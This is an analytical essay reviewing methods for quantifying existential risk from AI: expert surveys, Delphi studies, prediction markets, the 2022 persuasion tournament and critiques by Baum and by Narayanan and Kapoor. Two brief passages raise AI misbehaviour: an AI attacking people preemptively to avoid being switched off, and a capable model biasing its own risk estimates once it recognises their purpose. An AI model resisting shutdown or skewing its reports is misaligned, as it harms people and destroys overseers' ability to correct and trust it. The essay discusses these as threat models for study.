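Beard and colleagues included three surveys with figures for AI. Sandberg and Bostrom ran an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, where the median answer was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%. Vincent Müller and Bostrom later approached about 550 people, mostly AI researchers and attendees of conferences on the theory of AI, and 170 replied. On average, they gave an 18% chance that AI as capable as people would lead to an existential catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Their median estimate was a 5%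 chance of a long-run outcome as bad as human extinction.

The 18% and 5% estimates may not reflect much disagreement, because the first is a mean and the second a median. For example, five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of about 18%. Both surveys asked people to assume that very capable AI would arrive, and set no deadline for the disaster, so neither figure is comparable with the 2008 estimate.

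Grace's team repeated its survey on a larger scale in late 2023, with 2,778 researchers, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. The team also asked in different ways about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% for this happening at all, but 10% for it happening because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Whether the median is 5% or 10% probably depends as much on the wording as on any settled view.

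Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report gave a range of 0 to 10% for AI over the next hundred years. They combined a literature review, workshops and individual judgements, but Beard and colleagues complained that the process was not transparent. According to Rowe and Beard, the report's probability for unknown risks came solely from the 2008 survey. The survey's 5% for AI lies in the middle of the report's range, but this agreement would be weak confirmation if the report's AI figure also drew on the survey.

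Medians cause a further problem when someone tries to combine them. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that superintelligence is developed, and the chance that it causes extinction if it is:

| | Superintelligence | Extinction, given superintelligence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

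Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25, but the median of the experts' own products is 0.09. Means have the same problem, since the product of the means is also 0.25 but the mean of the products is 0.14. Anyone using a survey this way should multiply each person's answers before combining the results, which is impossible if the surveyors published only the medians.

For some decisions, the median expert estimate is the wrong figure to use. Alexey Turchin argued that people preparing for dangerous AI should plan around the earliest date it might arrive. If the median estimate is thirty years but a tenth of experts expect it within five, safety work that takes twenty years could come too late.

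### Giving some people more weight

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the analyst already has or will soon get. For each, the expert gives a middle value, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about two of 20 true answers should fall outside these ranges. An expert who misses eight gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight. If one expert has a weight of 0.8 and estimates a risk at 1%, and another has a weight of 0.2 and estimates it at 20%, the combined estimate is 4.8%, compared with a simple average of 10.5%.

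Weighting experts by their performance on test questions received a slightly lower grade for rigour than surveys, even though several studies have found that it predicts better than simple averaging. The method is hard to apply to existential risk because analysts can't write test questions about past extinctions. They could instead test people on AI milestones due next year, but nobody knows how skill at predicting those relates to skill at predicting the long-term future. Rowe and Beard doubted that the two skills are necessarily related.

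Other ways of weighting experts' answers also have problems. Colleagues' ratings of each other mean little in this field. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts on ice sheets the same question two years apart to see whose answers were stable. But an answer may change either because it was a guess or because the expert has learned something.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked over 2,000 people to forecast world events and tracked their results. It identified a small group of "superforecasters" who consistently did well, even against intelligence professionals. The project used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The superforecasters were considerably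 less accurate on events more than 12 months away.

The Brier score is also almost useless for evaluating forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives the century, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.1% chance will score 0.000001 and one who gave it a 5% chance will score 0.0025. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one estimate was fifty times the other.

### Improving judgements through training and discussion

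Enhanced solicitation tries to improve people's judgements rather than choose between them, for example through training beforehand. In Tetlock's project, an hour of training in probability noticeably improved forecasts, as did working in teams and keeping score, although the project took four years to assemble its best team.

Careful questioning can help too. David Manheim interviewed specialists in infectious disease about the chance that a natural disease would kill a billion people. When many rejected the idea outright, he pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. The experts ended up agreeing reasonably well, and only one still thought it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. None would let Manheim quote them, because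 they feared for their reputations. Beard and colleagues count this as a success, and the questioning probably did produce more thoughtful answers. But Manheim argued for only one side, so his arguments may have produced some of the agreement.

The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, has experts influence each other without meeting:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
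2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and asks people with extreme answers to justify them.
3. The experts answer again, changing their estimates if they wish. The facilitator may repeat the process several times.

Under the newer IDEA protocol, experts investigate the question and make a first estimate, then discuss their differences directly. Each gives a second estimate anonymously, and the organiser combines these, usually by averaging. Experts do not have to agree, which avoids the pressure in some Delphi studies to reach a consensus, though people who have met may still defer to whoever speaks with most authority. Discussion can also move a group towards the views of its more extreme members, and neither IDEA nor Delphi can correct a badly chosen panel.

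By 2020 nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk. Beard and colleagues recommended Delphi or IDEA for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and more structured elicitation for AI in general.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as £1, if an event happens. If the contract costs 3p, anyone who thinks the chance is above 3% has a reason to buy, so the price approximates the traders' combined estimate. This fails for extinction because nobody would be left to collect the £1. Sellers would never have to pay out, so they would keep selling until the price was close to zero, however great the danger. A contract that pays if humanity survives would instead trade close to £1 however great the danger, because buyers would have no use for the money they lost if humanity died out.

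Even if someone could pay out, the long wait would distort the price. At 3% interest, £1 due in 75 years is worth about 11p today, so few people would tie up money to correct a small pricing error. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that prediction markets are fairly well calibrated near the end of a contract but considerably biased long before it.

Users of Metaculus, which Beard and colleagues classed as a prediction market, submit probabilities for points instead of trading. Metaculus asks them to answer its question on human extinction by 2100 in good faith, because nobody could award the points if humanity went extinct. Hadshar gives Metaculus's figure for extinction from AI by 2100 as 1.9%. The economist Robin Hanson suggested trading places in survival shelters, which would be valuable after a catastrophe unless it killed everybody. Markets on near misses seem more practical, because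 traders could survive to be paid. They could bet, for instance, on whether a terrorist group will detonate a nuclear weapon.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's tournament has come closest to what Beard and colleagues recommended. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. They worked alone and then in teams over four stages, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. For questions that nobody could check for decades, FRI used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicted what the other participants would say and was scored on the accuracy of that prediction.

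The median forecasts for AI were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of discussion, the AI experts still thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would come. A large gap remained when FRI asked people, in a follow-up survey, to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

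Much of the argument was about whether AI could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics said that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that an AI could use many means, including engineered diseases, and might attack first to avoid being switched off. Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters, like the experts, gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk.

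The people who scored best on reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among the top superforecasters and 0.24% among the top experts. The top expert group had only five people. The superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the group's opinion, so it can't show that the opinion is right.

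In 2025, FRI scored the tournament's short-term questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Across all subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate. These results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of the risk from AI, but they don't establish that the experts' higher estimates are right, because someone can underestimate AI's capabilities and still overestimate its danger.

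### A Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a large Delphi study on AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert assessed risks within their own areas of knowledge from a list of 24. To show how uncertain they were, they divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

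The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With cost-effective precautions, this estimate fell to 12%.

However, "catastrophic" meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, and the scale had no separate level for extinction. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 times as many people, so the 21.5% does not conflict with the tournament experts' 0.35% by 2030. Adding the 18 probabilities together would not give the total risk, because one disaster could count under several of them.

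Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI. Much of the disagreement also remained after the rounds, especially over how likely the worst outcomes were. They write in their introduction that the 2022 tournament's forecasters put human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. This mistake is smaller than the one over Stern's figure, but it shows how easily people lose track of a number's source when they repeat it.

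### Language models in place of experts

Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and their time is expensive. Researchers have therefore started using language models to simulate experts, as they did for cyberattacks in the 2025 risk-modelling methodology. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed this approach in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 specialists.

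Early studies of language models' estimates have had mixed results. In some, the estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers. Capstick and colleagues used a language model to generate priors for statistical models, and let human experts improve the priors by adding knowledge in ordinary language. Selby and colleagues found such priors informative, but biased towards well-documented settings and inconsistent between language models. In cybersecurity, another team obtained estimates that were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that their absolute size is right.

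Agreement with human experts is a weak test of a language model's estimates when the humans disagree as much as they did in the tournament. A model could match the superforecasters on extinction and differ from the AI experts by a factor of eight. Its training data probably also includes the published surveys, in which case an answer of 5% would mostly repeat opinions already counted.

Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the danger from AI is circular. A more capable system might recognise what its answers were for, which might bias them. Policymakers may also distrust even good estimates. Jackson and colleagues would still use language models, but within a structured process like Delphi and with human experts overseeing the results.

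## How the ratings compare and how others answered them

Together, the grades for the ten methods make up the full comparison by Beard and colleagues, with an asterisk where they were less sure:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
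| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High / Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low / Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low / Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High / Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
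| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Beard, Rowe and Fox may have more doubts than the asterisks in their table show. In the text, they also express less confidence in the rigour grade for enhanced solicitation, which has no asterisk.

### What the authors concluded

Every method has at least one grade of Low or worse, so Beard and colleagues did not name a best one. They advised researchers to choose a method based on the team's resources, whether the work is for science or policy, and how people will use the findings. In practice, researchers seemed to choose mostly by hazard, and Beard and colleagues thought most of the methods could be applied far more widely.

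Beard, Rowe and Fox considered structured elicitation especially underused. They saw the field's two greatest challenges as combining knowledge from different disciplines and making judgements under uncertainty, and methods like Delphi have a good reputation for both.

Beard and colleagues were more critical of how researchers use estimates than of the methods themselves. Any of the ten methods can be applied well or badly. Researchers kept repeating poor estimates, some of them discredited, when better ones existed. Many authors also failed to explain their reasoning or say how uncertain they were, though doing so would have taken little extra effort. Beard and colleagues blamed concern for reputation, since admitting uncertainty makes an author look less credible and showing the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

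This is plausible, but they offered little evidence for it. The disease experts who refused to let Manheim quote them did fear for their reputations, but they were worried about discussing such extreme events at all. Rowe and Beard had suggested another explanation in 2018, that some authors were not trying to predict anything. Someone who picks a number to persuade an audience has little reason to publish a range around it.

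### Separating likelihood from confidence

As an example of good practice, Beard and colleagues pointed to the IPCC, whose authors describe the likelihood of a finding separately from their confidence in it. The likelihood terms have fixed meanings. "About as likely as not" covers probabilities from 33% to 66%, and each of the other six sets a minimum or a maximum:

| Minimum | Term | Maximum | Term |
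|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | Likely | 33% | Unlikely |
| 90% | Very likely | 10% | Very unlikely |
| 99% | Virtually certain | 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |

Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. In 2013, for instance, the IPCC wrote with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. Rowe and Beard thought an assessor might have much more confidence in an estimate for asteroid impacts than in one for AI, and that saying so would encourage experts to work towards greater agreement.

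The confidence ratings would be easier to apply to existential risk than the likelihood terms. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and a risk of one in a billion. Researchers would need several more terms for probabilities below 1%, where many of their estimates lie.

### Comparing the methods in pairs

Beard and colleagues compared a few pairs of methods directly, and readers can use their table to compare the rest. If one method does at least as well as another on all four criteria, and better on at least one, it ranks higher overall however much weight someone gives each criterion.

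Fault trees have the same grades as surveys and prediction markets, except for a higher one on utility. Yet Beard and colleagues named surveys, along with toy models, as the best of the more accessible methods. Bayesian networks have the same grades as enhanced solicitation for rigour, accessibility and utility, and a higher one for uncertainty, yet enhanced solicitation was the method Beard and colleagues most wanted researchers to adopt.

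This is not a strong reason to reject the recommendation. The ratings for Bayesian networks and enhanced solicitation differ by only one level on a coarse scale, and the lower of the two grades has an asterisk. Nobody had yet built a Bayesian network for existential risk, so the method's grades describe what it might achieve.

Bayesian networks and fault trees also need probabilities as inputs, and for an unprecedented event many of these have to come from experts. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol, a form of enhanced solicitation, to get the probabilities for their Bayesian networks on cyberattacks. A team studying AI would therefore probably combine a network or fault tree with expert elicitation, but the table has no grade for the combination.

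### How the grades changed between 2018 and 2020

Rowe and Beard had published an earlier set of grades in their working paper, using only Low, Medium and High. Six of their methods have a reasonably close counterpart in the later table. An arrow shows a change from 2018 to 2020, leaving out the asterisks:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | High → Low | Low | High | Medium → Low |
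| Individual opinion | Low → Low / Medium | High → Very Low | High | High → Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | High → Medium | High → Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium → Low | Medium | Medium → Low |
| Delphi → enhanced solicitation | High → High / Medium | High → Medium | Low | High → Medium |
| Cooke's method → weighted aggregation | High → Low / Medium | High → Low | Medium → Low | Medium → Low |

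Of the 24 grades, 15 fell and only one rose between 2018 and 2020. New definitions of the criteria explain some of these changes. In 2018, handling uncertainty included producing a useful result when very little is known. This favoured individual opinion, because a person can always offer one. By 2020 the criterion gave more weight to overcoming bias, which individual opinion does badly. The new utility criterion replaced a narrower one about how easily people could communicate and use the results, and also considered credibility with scientists.

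The drop in extrapolation's rating looks more like a change of mind. In 2018, Rowe and Beard took rigour to mean avoiding arbitrary judgements. They proposed ranking estimates much as medical researchers rank evidence, with frequencies from past events near the top and intuitive guesses at the bottom. In 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox graded extrapolation lower for rigour than individual opinion.

The ratings for Cooke's method fell on every criterion, though partly because the later category included weaker ways of weighting experts. The arguments about the method itself had hardly changed, as both papers cite the same study in its favour and make the same objection to using it to estimate extinction risk.

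Delphi had the top grade on three of the four criteria in 2018, and no other method matched it on all three. The earlier grades therefore supported the recommendation to use Delphi more strongly than the later ones did. Several grades moved by two levels or more in two years, so the one-level advantage of Bayesian networks over enhanced solicitation could easily disappear in another evaluation.

### Baum's reply on severity

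Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and one of the researchers behind the fault trees for superintelligence, replied in *Futures* in 2020 with *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He welcomed the evaluation but wanted more attention to severity, which Beard, Rowe and Fox had left aside. He divided the probability that an event causes an existential catastrophe into two parts:

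P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability of the event, such as a nuclear war. P2 is the probability that the event, if it happens, is severe enough to pass the threshold for an existential catastrophe, which Baum took here to be the collapse of civilisation.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century. If war comes, there is a 50% chance that it kills less than a tenth of humanity, a 30% chance that it kills between a tenth and a half, and a 20% chance that it kills more than half. If civilisation would collapse only after losing half its people, P2 is 20% and the risk of collapse is 2%. But nobody knows where the threshold is. If losing a tenth would be enough, P2 is 50% and the risk is 5%. Someone who thought the two thresholds equally likely would use 35% for P2, which makes the risk 3.5%.

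The two parts require different kinds of research. Analysts can often estimate P1 with standard methods, but P2 depends on how well the survivors would cope. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, for example, used accident estimates for P1 but assumed a value for P2.

Baum also discussed catastrophes that unfold at different speeds or overlap. A society might survive a war or a pandemic but not both at once, and separate estimates for the two would not account for this danger. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review that cites Beard and colleagues' evaluation, lists three obstacles to robust probabilities: interacting risks, extremely rare events and unprecedented events. Beard and colleagues had already noted that a global catastrophe usually involves an initial disaster, a wider breakdown that spreads it, and a failure to take precautions.

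In their rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) pointed out that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be normative, meaning they involve a value judgement. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, had defined a global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilisation, which is mostly a factual matter. But some people count any outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects as a catastrophe, and what they consider ruin depends partly on what they value. Two people could agree on everything that would follow a nuclear war and still choose different thresholds for catastrophe, and a better model would not settle their disagreement.

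### Whether better methods have to be harder

Baum also found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. The grades mostly support him. Counting Very Low as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, with half points for grades that straddle two levels, the averages are:

| Accessibility | Number of methods | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
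| Medium | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Low | 3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Very Low | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Weighted aggregation is the clearest exception. It is harder to use than a survey, but it has a lower grade for rigour and no higher grade for any other criterion.

The pattern might also arise even if effort did not improve estimates. Researchers soon give up methods that are both difficult and poor, so most of the methods left to evaluate are either easy or good. Weighted aggregation also fits this explanation. Nobody had used it to assess existential risk, and it was in the table because it had worked well elsewhere.

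In their rejoinder, Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that researchers could easily improve on both. According to their original paper, a few hours of calibration training would improve individual estimates, and writing out the reasoning step by step might even make an estimate easier to reach. Both sides can be right, because the trade-off applies to methods used well, and Beard and colleagues had found that most authors did not use them well.

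### When a decision needs a number

Baum's third argument was that risk managers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should start from the decisions people have to make. Suppose a safeguard costs £5 million a year and would prevent one in ten accidental nuclear wars, each of which would do £10 trillion of damage. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of such a war is above 0.0005% a year. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 90% interval for a war between the United States and Russia was 0.001% to 7%. The whole interval is above the break-even point, so narrowing it would not change the decision.

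In their rejoinder, Beard and colleagues also stressed that the appropriate kinds of claim depend on the context. Rowe and Beard wrote in 2018 that prediction requires an accurate probability, but that prioritisation might need only a ranking, and coordination might need only a figure that enough people would accept. They warned that a mistaken number can be worse than none, and suggested treating most estimates as a rough guide to which risks differ by orders of magnitude.

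By 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox were arguing more strongly for estimating the probabilities of risks. Some futurists describe many possible futures without saying how likely each is. Beard and colleagues replied that people trying to prevent catastrophes have to set priorities and weigh one risk against another. For instance, research on altered flu viruses might help prevent a pandemic or might cause one.

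A ranking is not always enough for setting priorities. Suppose threat A is more likely than threat B, but the same money would reduce the probability of A by 1% of its current level and that of B by 10%. B is better to fund unless A is ten or more times as likely, so the funder needs at least a rough ratio of the two probabilities.

### The case against using AI estimates in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose using such numbers in AI policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They think all three kinds of justification a forecaster can offer fail for extinction from AI.

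A probability can be based on past experience, as when an insurer looks at similar drivers, but animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. It can also be based on a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

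A track record can't show whom to trust either, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people for overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two answer different questions, the first would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

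The figure of a trillion questions is so high mainly because it assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if all of them concerned such rare events. That is still a lot, and doing well on them would not show that a forecaster's skill extends to extinction. But overestimating rare events is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

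They also expect the published estimates to be too high, because people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader pointed out in a comment beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides, and that this claim needs evidence too.

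*Big bang, low bar* (2024), on how to treat public warnings of disaster, answers this kind of argument. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have only rough and contested expert judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to consider an estimate despite its weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much weight a government should give 0.25% or 12%.

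Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to AI risk forecasts as academic work, and like Beard and colleagues they want forecasters to explain their methods. They praise the tournament for doing so, but say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report combined numbers. They also doubt that a number helps much with coordination, since people interpret it so differently. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

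They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Like Baum's argument, this approach works well for cheap precautions. It doesn't help with an expensive measure that would be worthwhile at a 10% risk but not at 0.01%, because that decision depends on the estimates forecasters disagree about. Setting priorities may be easier, since both groups in the tournament put AI first for extra funding despite their very different estimates.
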